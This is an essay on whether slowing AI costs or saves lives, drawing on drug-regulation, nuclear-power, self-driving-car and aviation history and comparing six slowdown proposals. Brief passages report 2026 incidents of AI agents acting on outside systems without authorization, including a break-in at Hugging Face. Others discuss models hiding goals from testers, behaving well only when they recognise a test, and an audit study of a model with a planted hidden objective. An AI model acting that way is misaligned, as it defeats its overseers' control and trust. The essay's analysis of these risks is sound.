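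Leading the Future, a political group backed by Andreessen's firm, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges to support candidates friendly to AI. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved 20,000 people. But Andreessen and his partners promised in 2012 to give at least half of their income from venture capital to charity. People who campaign to slow AI also spend money that could have bought bed nets.

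This objection bears on whether the accusers are sincere, but it doesn't answer their argument. Someone who has never donated to a soup kitchen can still be right that closing it would leave people hungry.

The failure to use known remedies does count against the argument in another way, because if children still die for want of a cheap bed net, they may also go without a cure that AI discovers. In 2025 the American government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, and researchers writing in *The Lancet* estimated that the cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. This modelled figure may be too high, but it shows how heavily poor people's survival depends on decisions unrelated to AI's capabilities. A techno-optimist can answer that AI may make treatment so cheap that poor countries no longer need donors. AI Consult, at four cents a patient, has already made advice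 that cheap, but it has not done the same for drugs, nurses or roads.

### How much of the delay would reach patients

The highest estimate of the lives lost to delay assumes that AI would prevent every death, which puts the toll at about 62 million for each year of delay. The toll from a slowdown limited to frontier models would be lower for three reasons. AI might prevent only some deaths, even after its discoveries have spread. Some of the progress would come from existing models and specialised tools, which the slowdown would not restrict. And new treatments would have to wait for trials, money and clinics anyway, so slowing AI by a year would delay them by less than a year.

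Nobody has measured any of these shares, so the figures below are judgements. They leave out superintelligence for the moment.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of that progress that needs new frontier models | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of the delay that reaches patients | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Share of the full cost that is real | about 2% | about 8% | 30% |
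| Deaths for each year of progress lost | 1 million | 5 million | 19 million |

The low column fits someone who gives weight to the Nairobi results and the ordinary success rate in Phase 2. The high column fits someone who largely accepts Amodei's forecast and thinks the hardest problems in biology need more capable general models. A slowdown that delayed progress by two years would double the deaths, to between 2 and 37 million. Two years at half speed would delay it by only one year.

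Most of the deaths from slowing AI would come years later, when the treatments it delayed would have arrived. At first, the deaths would probably be mainly among sick people in rich countries, who get new drugs soonest. The poor would lose something too, but they are more likely to lack money or a clinic than a new drug. So the charge that slowing AI fails the sick is stronger than the charge that it fails the poor.

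The estimate changes if superintelligence would soon cure ageing, as Bostrom supposes. It could then prevent nearly every death, and it would certainly need new frontier models. Only the queues would reduce the death toll from delay, and perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of it would remain, or 31 to 50 million deaths for each year lost. But anyone who uses these figures has to take the danger of superintelligence just as seriously, because the same launch would bring both the cure and the risk. Even at 50 million deaths, a year's delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by about 0.6 percentage points.

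## When past caution cost lives and when it saved them

Any estimate of the harm from slowing AI depends on guesses about machines that nobody has built. Techno-optimists also argue from history, saying that fear of new drugs, nuclear reactors and driverless cars has killed more people than the technologies themselves. Their opponents cite thalidomide and the Boeing 737 Max. All these cases come with figures, most of which are disputed.

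### Thalidomide

Many pregnant women took thalidomide, a sedative, in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1960 the American company Merrell asked the FDA to let it sell the drug. The application went to Frances Oldham Kelsey, who, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, judged the studies incomplete and thought they didn't support the maker's claims. While she withheld approval, doctors in Europe noticed many babies with missing or very short arms and legs, and Germany took the drug off the market in November 1961. It had harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but only an estimated 17 in the United States. Some of those 17 children's mothers had obtained it abroad. Others got it from American doctors, who, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports, had received millions of pills for so-called clinical trials.

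Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that approving thalidomide would have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 American victims. But Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, thinks the agency was mostly lucky. Thirteen of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the danger, and *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* likewise reports that routine rodent tests found the drug harmless. If Kelsey had only demanded more laboratory studies, she might have approved it.

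Kelsey deserves a little more credit than that, because she had asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy before the news from Germany arrived. But Gieringer is right that her delay worked because other countries hadn't waited. If they had all been as careful, he says, Americans might have been the ones to discover the danger.

### The invisible graveyard

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove a drug was both safe and effective before they could sell it. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who consider this law a second and worse thalidomide tragedy because it kept good drugs from patients for six decades. They add that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the first tragedy. They are mostly right about the first tragedy, since the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law and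 the drug worked well as a sedative. But the new law also let the FDA control how companies tested drugs on people, and loosely supervised testing was one way the pills had reached American women.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what the law cost. Companies introduced about 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He predicted from the growth of the drug market that the number would have stayed at about 41 without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to it. He put the net harm to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year, but this figure doesn't measure how many people died.

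Gieringer shares Peltzman's dislike of the law but doubts that it explains the whole fall in new drugs. The fall began some months before the law took effect, other countries saw a similar decline, and drug companies may have become more careful after thalidomide even without the law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly answers these doubts. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961 but about half as many from 1966 to 1971, so something specific to America was holding drugs back.

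Peltzman also claimed that the law did nothing to improve the mix of drugs on sale, but his own evidence for this is shaky. He counted the drugs in the American Medical Association's reviews whose value the reviewers doubted in any way. The share fell by roughly half, from 16 of the 80 drugs reviewed from 1960 to 1962 to 9 of the 94 reviewed from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman called the drop suggestive but too uncertain to rely on, because a drop that large could arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

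Gieringer tried to count the deaths caused by delays in drug approval. With help from doctors, he estimated how far new drugs had reduced deaths from high blood pressure, strokes, infections and other diseases between 1950 and 1977, then assumed that a delay in approval would have postponed the whole improvement. For delays of 8 to 19 months, which were typical when he wrote, he got between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths a decade. He estimated that the FDA, by being stricter than other countries, prevented 5,000 deaths and serious injuries a decade, or 10,000 at most.

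He calls his figures rough, and they probably overstate the deaths. Most of the improvement came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA approved drugs quickly. He also admits that doctors made little use of the first drugs for high blood pressure for more than a decade, until a public campaign encouraged them. Approving those drugs a year sooner might therefore have saved far less than a full year's worth of lives.

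The best single case against the FDA is beta blockers, which lower the risk of a second heart attack. The agency approved the first one for this use in November 1981 and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. There had been evidence for the treatment since 1974. Gieringer multiplies by seven years and gets 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, several times the toll of thalidomide. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, published by CEI, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, puts the toll as high as 100,000 by starting from 17,000 lives a year. Both calculations assume that the 1974 evidence should have convinced everyone and that every suitable patient would have had the drug at once. Doctors could also have prescribed an older beta blocker that was on sale in America throughout, though few liked to use a drug in a way the FDA hadn't approved. Even if the true figure is a quarter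 of Gieringer's, more than 11,000 people died because of the delay.

In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok says people who die because a good drug is delayed lie in an "invisible graveyard". Officials know that newspapers will blame them for the victims of a bad drug, but not for the victims of delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. After four months his team was ready to recommend approval. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but timidly refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

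Tabarrok also discusses a study by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who asked how sure a regulator should be that a drug works. The usual rule accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug. They calculated that the limit should depend on the disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with advanced disease within five years, they found that the FDA should accept a 27.9 per cent chance. For prostate cancer, they found that it should be stricter than it is and accept only 1.2 per cent.

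### When approval came too fast

In 1992 Congress let drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for faster decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the quicker access saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the loss from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years.

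One of those drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it caused heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in America. If 44 per cent of those patients died, as they assumed, Vioxx killed at least 39,000 people. A senior FDA official objected that these were not real deaths but estimates from a mathematical model. If the victims lost sixteen years each, even 39,000 deaths would amount to about 620,000 lost years of life, twice Philipson and colleagues' highest estimate of the years saved by faster approval.

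Nobody knows whether a slower review would have caught the problem, but the harm from one widely used drug may have outweighed the benefits of years of good decisions. Someone adding up the record before 2004 would have missed that harm. Quick approval sometimes has equally large benefits. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan finds that the quick approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented benefits.

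On balance, the evidence on drugs favours the techno-optimists, because the FDA was too slow with some important medicines, and many people died. But it favours them by less than the four to one or ten to one that the FDA's critics sometimes suggest.

### Reactors and chimneys

Nuclear power is Andreessen's main example. In his manifesto, he blames the precautionary principle for holding it back and calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He cites a plan, which he credits to President Nixon, for 1,000 American reactors by 2000. The country has never had more than 112.

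The safety case for nuclear power is very strong. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal plants killed about 25 people for each terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while gas killed about 3 and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl, by far the worst nuclear accident, range from about 4,000 among the people most exposed to some 60,000 across Europe, and even the highest is a small fraction of 1.8 million.

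It is much harder to say how many more people would be alive if fear hadn't stopped the construction of reactors. In 2017 Peter Lang, an Australian engineer, estimated that reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if they had kept getting cheaper and spreading as fast as they did in the 1960s. But American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and building costs and interest rates had risen. Safety rules and bad management each caused some of the rise in costs. Caution can therefore account for only some of the deaths in Lang's total, and nobody has shown how many.

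Germany is a cleaner test, because its reactors were already running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government decided to close them all by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate what would have happened if the reactors closed in the first years had stayed open. In a 2019 working paper, they found that coal plants, gas plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they gave a lower range for the policy's total cost but still attributed most of it to these deaths. Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated in 2019 that Germany and Japan could together have prevented 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power.

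Defenders of the phase-out say it helped win support for wind and solar power, which then grew quickly. If so, Germany might have built fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors, and the comparison overstates the deaths. The estimates also depend on how deadly one thinks small amounts of soot are. The closures also removed some risk of an accident, but that risk would balance 1,100 deaths a year only if Germany could have expected an accident that killed 10,000 people about once every nine years. The world has had one accident on anything like that scale in seventy years of nuclear power.

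Japan also closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people responded by heating their homes less, and estimated that more people died from the cold as a result than from the accident. Most of the accident deaths were due to the evacuation, which killed about 2,000 people, many of them old or already in hospital. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation.

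So Andreessen has chosen his example well. He goes wrong only in treating the whole history of nuclear power as a story about fear.

### Waiting for a better driver

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how safe self-driving cars should be before they go on sale. They compared allowing the cars on the road when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer, and ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve.

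Kalra and Groves found that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for safer ones in almost every case they compared. In some cases, the difference exceeded half a million lives over several decades. The early cars prevent some deaths straight away, and their makers learn from driving them, so later cars improve sooner. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that their argument assumes people would go on accepting the cars after seeing them kill, which a public that expects perfection from machines might not do.

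In practice, Waymo, the leading American company, waited until its cars were much more than 10 per cent safer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews the peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The largest, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. Crashes with serious injuries were about 85 per cent rarer than with human drivers, and the biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar gap in insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average driver, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars with modern safety aids.

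Waymo's own staff did much of this research, and the company chooses where its cars go, mostly cities with mild weather. The injury data are convincing, but it is too early to measure how far the cars reduce deaths. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary drivers would have had only two or three deaths over that distance.

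Several places still keep driverless taxis out. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a proposal to allow them outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. In Boston, councillors have proposed requiring a human in every car. Safety is only one reason for the opposition, and many opponents are drivers who fear for their jobs.

These restrictions have probably led to very few deaths so far. If all of Waymo's driving has prevented two deaths, keeping a few hundred of its cars out of New York has led to almost no extra ones. Far more people would die if such rules held back the technology everywhere. If self-driving cars did all of America's driving and cut road deaths by 80 per cent, they would save about 32,000 lives a year.

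Haste has slowed the technology too. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main rival, hit a woman whom another driver had just knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company hadn't been frank about what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, closed the taxi service the following year, while Waymo, which had moved more slowly, is still operating.

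### The 737 Max

Boeing launched the 737 Max in 2011 because Airbus was selling a more efficient aeroplane. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading from that sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. In March 2019 the same thing happened in Ethiopia, and 157 people died.

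Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent for AI, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. An accelerationist could blame dishonesty rather than speed, but the competition gave Boeing a reason to be dishonest, since new pilot training would have made the Max slower and more expensive to introduce. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency.

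The months between the crashes matter most for an argument about caution. After the first crash, the American aviation regulator estimated that without a fix the Max might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its working life, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding it then would have cost airlines a lot of money and inconvenienced passengers, but it would have saved 157 lives. Regulators grounded it anyway after the second crash, for twenty months in America.

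A techno-optimist will rightly point out that 346 deaths is a small number compared with the tens of thousands who may have died waiting for beta blockers. That is a good reason not to judge by headlines. But if Graham is right about Vioxx, haste has also done harm on that larger scale.

### AI's own alarms

When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that people could use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Czerniawski, writing for Blaze Media, says GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization" and thinks the warning was partly a response to the politics of the time, when many people blamed fake news for Hillary Clinton's defeat.

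OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, warning that people could use it to produce spam and lies. The warning was early. GPT-2 wrote too badly to be of much use to swindlers, but later models write well enough, and swindlers use them. The delay did little harm, since almost no researchers needed the model. It may have done more harm to OpenAI's credibility, because critics still bring it up.

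More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 to allow time to agree on safety rules. No laboratory paused, companies built more capable models within about a year, and no catastrophe followed. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then. The letter hadn't predicted a disaster within six months, but any signatory who expected the next generation of models to be catastrophic was wrong.

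At the middle estimate of five million deaths for each year of progress lost, the six-month pause the letter advised would have led to about 2.5 million deaths if it had done no good. The pause would have been worth it if it had lowered the chance of catastrophe by just 0.03 percentage points, but nobody can tell from the uneventful years since then whether it would have.

In 2026, several laboratories reported that their agents had acted on outside computer systems without authorization. The incidents did limited damage, and they don't show that a later model would escape human control for good. But people who worried about AI had predicted for years that it would do things its makers hadn't approved, and many of their opponents had called this science fiction. Unlike some earlier warnings about AI, this one has proved partly correct.

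### Losses that people recovered from

A techno-optimist can fairly claim that excessive caution has killed many people and that hardly anyone notices these deaths. The beta blockers and the German coal plants count against the claim that slowing down is always the safe choice.

Several of the worst cases of caution, however, began with an accident. Thalidomide led to the 1962 US drug law, and Fukushima led to the German and Japanese nuclear plant closures. Frightened voters and politicians overreacted, but to real accidents. So a techno-optimist who wants AI to spread quickly has a selfish reason to avoid an early disaster, because it could slow AI more than any open letter.

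Caution has sometimes caused little delay. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, for fear of creating a dangerous germ. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules that let most of the work resume. Homeland Security Newswire credits the meeting with keeping research from getting ahead of what people knew about its risks. The feared germ never appeared, and governments relaxed the rules within a few years. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made with the new methods, the drug that Miller's supervisor had been afraid to approve too quickly. The pause had a clear purpose, covered only some experiments, and ended after a few months.

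The losses in all these cases also had limits. Thalidomide and Vioxx harmed the people who took them, or their children. The 737 Max killed the people on two flights. Even the millions of deaths from coal were spread over decades, which gave people time to count them and build alternatives. Survivors could find the mistake and usually correct it. This took five months with the Max, five years with Vioxx and longer with the beta blockers. Germany's mistake will be harder to reverse because the country has begun dismantling its reactors.

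Tabarrok argues that regulators should lean towards approving drugs and worry more than they do about rejecting good ones. He observes that when the FDA approves a bad drug, doctors see what happens to patients and the mistake gets corrected, but when it rejects a good one, the mistake usually goes uncorrected.

The same reasoning favors caution about a superintelligence that might kill everyone, because nobody could correct a mistaken launch. A mistaken delay could be corrected, but it could still last a long time because the people who die waiting are easy to overlook. American caution about thalidomide also worked because Germans had taken the drug first, whereas a superintelligence that endangers everyone can't be tried on a separate population first.

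### The visitors' book

Techno-optimists often treat past false alarms as evidence that the next warning will be wrong too. For ordinary dangers, this is sensible. If a village has evacuated ten times for floods that never came, its people may reasonably stay home the eleventh time, especially if other villages have kept records of real floods.

People who look back on history will always find that humanity survived, whatever the odds of extinction were. Their evidence is like a visitors' book in a mountain hut where climbers write whether the glacier was safe to cross. Every entry says that it was, because the climbers who fell never reached the hut. The book would look much the same whether one climber in a thousand had died or one in three. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate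 dangers that would kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that people may count humanity's survival as evidence in the ordinary way. A climber who has just crossed the glacier himself might have died, so his survival is some evidence that it was safe. On Thomas's view, a long run of survivals is likewise some evidence that the risks were low.

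A record of false alarms is still weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose people have survived twenty technologies that somebody said might end the world. If each had carried a 14 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving all twenty would have been about 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally use 5 per cent as the cutoff for ruling something out, so twenty false alarms can rule out, at best, a risk of more than about 14 per cent per technology. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 false alarms, and there haven't been 300 inventions that serious people thought might kill everyone.

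This calculation also assumes that the next danger is like the earlier ones. A bridge that has carried vans safely may still collapse under a forty-tonne lorry, so the lorry's driver should ask what the engineers think. GPT-2 and the successors of GPT-4 did no great harm, which shows that models of that kind were safe enough to release. People who fear superintelligence mostly agree with that, but it doesn't show that much more powerful models would be safe too.

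### What should make the fear smaller

The obvious reply is that this reasoning would protect any fear. Somebody who thinks the next radio telescope will summon hostile aliens can also say that the safety of past telescopes proves nothing and that nobody would survive to admit he was right. If no number of years without disaster can count against a warning, people could use such warnings to forbid anything.

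Humanity's record of survival tells us little about the risk of extinction if only survivors could be here to observe it. But an uninformative record doesn't make extinction more likely, so anyone warning of it still has to explain why the probability was high to begin with. Fortunately, people can test fears of extinction without waiting to see whether it happens.

When the Large Hadron Collider was about to start in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. The Earth's survival couldn't settle the question by itself, because nobody would be here to ask if the Earth had been destroyed. So Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that any dangerous black hole would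 have destroyed even faster. Astronomers can see many of these stars, and would have been here to notice if they were missing. This gave physicists good evidence against the fear without running the collider.

Near misses, by contrast, can show that a risk was greater than the record of disasters suggests. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, but in September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm. A historian who also counted occasions like this, when one person might have decided otherwise, would think the risk of nuclear war had been considerable.

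Both kinds of evidence exist for AI. If the theory that AI will escape control is right, systems far too weak to kill everyone should sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, hide this from their testers and exceed their authority, and training should not reliably stop them. Researchers can count how often this happens. People who fear AI should become less afraid if it becomes rarer as models become more capable and independent testers confirm this, while their critics should become more afraid if it becomes more common. The incidents of 2026 support the fear, but how strongly depends on whether the repairs Czerniawski recommends work on the next generation of models.

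Researchers can also test auditors by planting faults for them to find. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. If auditors kept finding planted faults in much stronger models, that would be a real reason for confidence that doesn't depend on AI not having caused a catastrophe yet.

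Good test results will always be somewhat less informative than bad ones, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. A clean record therefore deserves less weight, but still some. Someone who says in advance that no result could reassure her is not treating the danger as a question of fact.

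## How to tell prudence from timidity in AI policy

Excessive caution is a vice that can kill people, and one sign of it is a fear that no test result could reduce. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who leans towards slowing AI, lists technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, to show that such restraint is common. But one of her examples suggests that restraint can also do harm. She says the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

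The ban on strep A vaccines followed a trial in the 1960s in which a few vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, so the original fear was reasonable. But the ban stayed in force for years after researchers learned to make vaccines without the parts of the bacterium they suspected of causing the harm. Nobody knows how many people died because of the ban, since companies had still not brought a strep A vaccine to market nearly twenty years after it ended.

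### Marks of each fault

Cases like this suggest how to recognise excessive caution, and each of its marks has a counterpart in recklessness.

| | Too cautious | Too hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Good test results don't reduce the fear | Bad results and near misses don't reduce the confidence |
| Use of time | Nobody has said what the delay is for | Nobody has said why the benefits need this much speed |
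| Stopping point | No date or finding would end the delay | No finding would halt the work |
| Costs | The plan ignores people who will die waiting | The plan ignores people a failure would kill |
| Self-interest | Officials delay to avoid blame | Companies hurry for profit or glory and leave others to bear the harm |

Anyone can check a plan's stopping point or its use of time without knowing who wrote it. Self-interest is harder to detect and is weaker evidence of a plan's quality, because a selfish person can back a good plan. Knowing about people's self-interest mainly helps predict what they will do when the evidence changes.

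A single sign of timidity doesn't prove much. A supporter of a pause who ignores one reassuring test may think it was a bad test. The quickest check is to ask people on both sides what result would change their minds, and whether they would then act on it. As Bostrom points out, safety tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. According to The Indian Express, Trump told the audience that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Evidence doesn't seem to affect his confidence. Huang also rejects predictions of an AI apocalypse, but he says companies should slow down if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable. He has at least said when to slow down,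 though his test depends on a company noticing the problem and admitting it.

### Straightening a bent stick

Aristotle ends Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* with advice for people trying to find the mean. He thinks it is hard to hit exactly, so he offers three rules for getting close:

- Keep further from the worse of the two extremes. He quotes the order that Odysseus gives his helmsman in the *Odyssey*, to hold the ship clear of the surf and spray.
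- Notice which way you lean, from what pleases and pains you, and pull yourself the other way, as people do when they straighten a bent stick.
- Be most on guard against whatever is pleasant, because nobody judges pleasure impartially. The old men of Troy admired Helen's beauty and still thought she should go home.

Supporters of slowing AI think they must choose between a disaster that might kill everyone and a delay that will kill some people. Odysseus faced a similar choice in a strait between Charybdis, a whirlpool that could swallow his ship with everyone aboard, and Scylla, a monster who would snatch six men. He steered towards Scylla and lost the six. But a goddess had told Odysseus what lay on each side, and nobody has such reliable knowledge about AI.

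A techno-optimist can also quote Aristotle, who thinks cowardice is further from courage than rashness is, because rashness looks more like courage. By his rule, most people should lean towards boldness. But Aristotle is ranking faults of character. In policy, the worse extreme is the one that would do more harm, which varies by case. Waiting too long may well be worse with a promising cancer drug, but hurrying is worse with a system that has a serious chance of killing everyone.

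### The company and the regulator

An AI company earns money by releasing models, and its staff usually enjoy building them. Grace noticed similar temptations even among people who fear AI. Some find it painful to side with Luddites. Others think figuring out how minds work is too interesting to give up, or hope to live long enough to enjoy the wonders that advanced AI might bring. These are all pleasures in Aristotle's sense. So when a company's safety team argues for releasing a model on the date the sales team wanted, its managers should ask for stronger evidence than they would need to postpone it.

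A regulator whom the public blames only for visible harm will find it more comfortable to refuse than to approve, like the official who wouldn't sign the approval for genetically engineered insulin. She should therefore demand stronger evidence for delay than for approval.

Suppose the company and the regulator read the same report on an AI program that looks for tumours in X-rays. The report describes a few odd results that are probably harmless. The company is inclined to ignore them, so it should make itself look again. The regulator is inclined to order another year of trials, so she should make herself ask what anyone would learn from it. Advice to "be more careful" would help the company but make the regulator's judgment worse.

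Two of the rules conflict when the regulator is deciding on a system that might escape human control. She should correct her timidity but also keep well away from the worse extreme, a mistaken launch. Aristotle gives no formula for resolving this. A practical answer is to let her block the launch but require her to publish an estimate of the deaths her delay will cause, set a deadline for each decision, and publicly explain any extension. She would then face blame for waiting too long, but she could still block the launch.

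Amodei has proposed correcting both the leaning towards haste and the leaning towards delay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and agencies such as the FDA to approve drugs discovered by AI faster. Both proposals follow from the rules, though a techno-optimist might call them inconsistent. AI companies lean towards haste and drug regulators towards delay, and a drug that harms its first patients can be withdrawn.

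### Everyone claims the middle

One objection to Aristotle's account is that it gives no guidance, because anyone can claim to hold the mean by choosing which extremes to compare himself with. Amodei calls his company's course a middle way between withholding AI's benefits and building it recklessly. Krueger, who wants to stop frontier AI altogether, could say that he stands between people who would do nothing and people who would smash computers. Andreessen could point to somebody more reckless than he is.

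Aristotle observed that cowards call a brave man rash and rash men call him a coward, because each group places him nearer the opposite extreme. Amodei's critics on both sides would probably insult him whether or not he was right, so their insults aren't evidence for or against his plan.

The complaint is partly fair. A government can't work out from any theory of the mean how many months to wait, and Aristotle says that such judgements depend on perceiving the particular case. But the theory does rule out some bad reasoning. A plan is worse for having no stopping point, however moderate its author sounds, and a company that has never postponed anything can't show that it has corrected for its leaning.

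The mean can also be an extreme course of action rather than a compromise. Suppose a pilot finds ice on the wings. One passenger wants to take off at once and another wants to wait until the crew has removed all of it. Taking off with half the ice removed would be a compromise, but it might kill them both. The pilot should stay on the ground until all the ice is gone. Aristotle says that virtue is a mean by definition but an extreme with regard to what is best. In AI policy, the mean could be a full halt if AI is dangerous enough, or no slowdown at all if the danger is trivial.

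### Six proposals

| Proposal | What it slows | For how long | What the time is for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Agreeing on safety rules that outsiders would audit | Nothing specific after six months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Advanced AI, the computers behind it and research on better algorithms | No limit | Producing people clever enough to manage the transition | No stated test |
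| Bostrom's fast approach and late pause | Full deployment of a system capable of superintelligence | Months or a few years | Studying and testing the system itself | Good enough test results |
| Buterin's defensive acceleration | Nothing at first; most of the world's AI computing in an emergency | One or two years, if needed | Building defences | The end of the emergency period |
| Amodei's pacing | Growth in the capabilities of frontier models | Perhaps an extra year or two | Research on alignment, better safeguards and public debate | Outside evaluators' confirmation that a company has taken enough time |
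| Acceleration without new limits | Nothing | No delay | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Critics often forget that the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" had a clear use for the pause, which was to develop shared safety protocols. The proposal was weakest on how the pause would end. It called for "at least" six months, but didn't tie the end to any finding or specify what would extend it.

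According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time during a ban to genetically engineer a small team of exceptionally intelligent people who would guide humanity through the transition to superintelligence. Those people would have to be born, grow up and learn the subject, so the ban would probably last for decades, and a large share of the people now alive would die before it ended. If disaster is almost certain, this would still be better than building superintelligence now. But a ban that long needs a better account of what would end it, because a future government might keep it even after the original reason for fear was gone.

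Bostrom's approach does better on evidence, since test results would determine how long the pause lasted. Its weakness is that the pause comes when stopping is hardest. A company that has just built an extremely valuable machine, with a rival close behind, will have a strong motive to believe test results that favor proceeding. Aristotle's warning about pleasure applies most strongly then. The plan also has no earlier stopping point in case developers find danger sooner than they expected.

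Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, rather than every technology equally. The sick would lose nothing by this, and many would gain. Critics can fairly doubt that air filters and better software would stop a superintelligence. In 2025 he suggested keeping in reserve a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. This is a bold idea for a self-described techno-optimist, but somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as critical.

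Amodei takes the harms of waiting seriously, and his pacing proposal includes a programme of research. Its weakness is that nobody has specified the pace or how much time would be enough.

Acceleration without new limits gives full weight to patients who are waiting. But in Andreessen's version nothing would ever halt the work, and Trump makes this problem worse by dismissing the danger as a hoax. An accelerationist could fix it without giving up much by naming in advance the test results or incidents that would make him stop. Czerniawski, who wants companies to correct the faults behind the 2026 incidents, is already close to this position. If AI turns out to be about as dangerous as earlier software, he is right and the other five proposals are too cautious or unnecessary.

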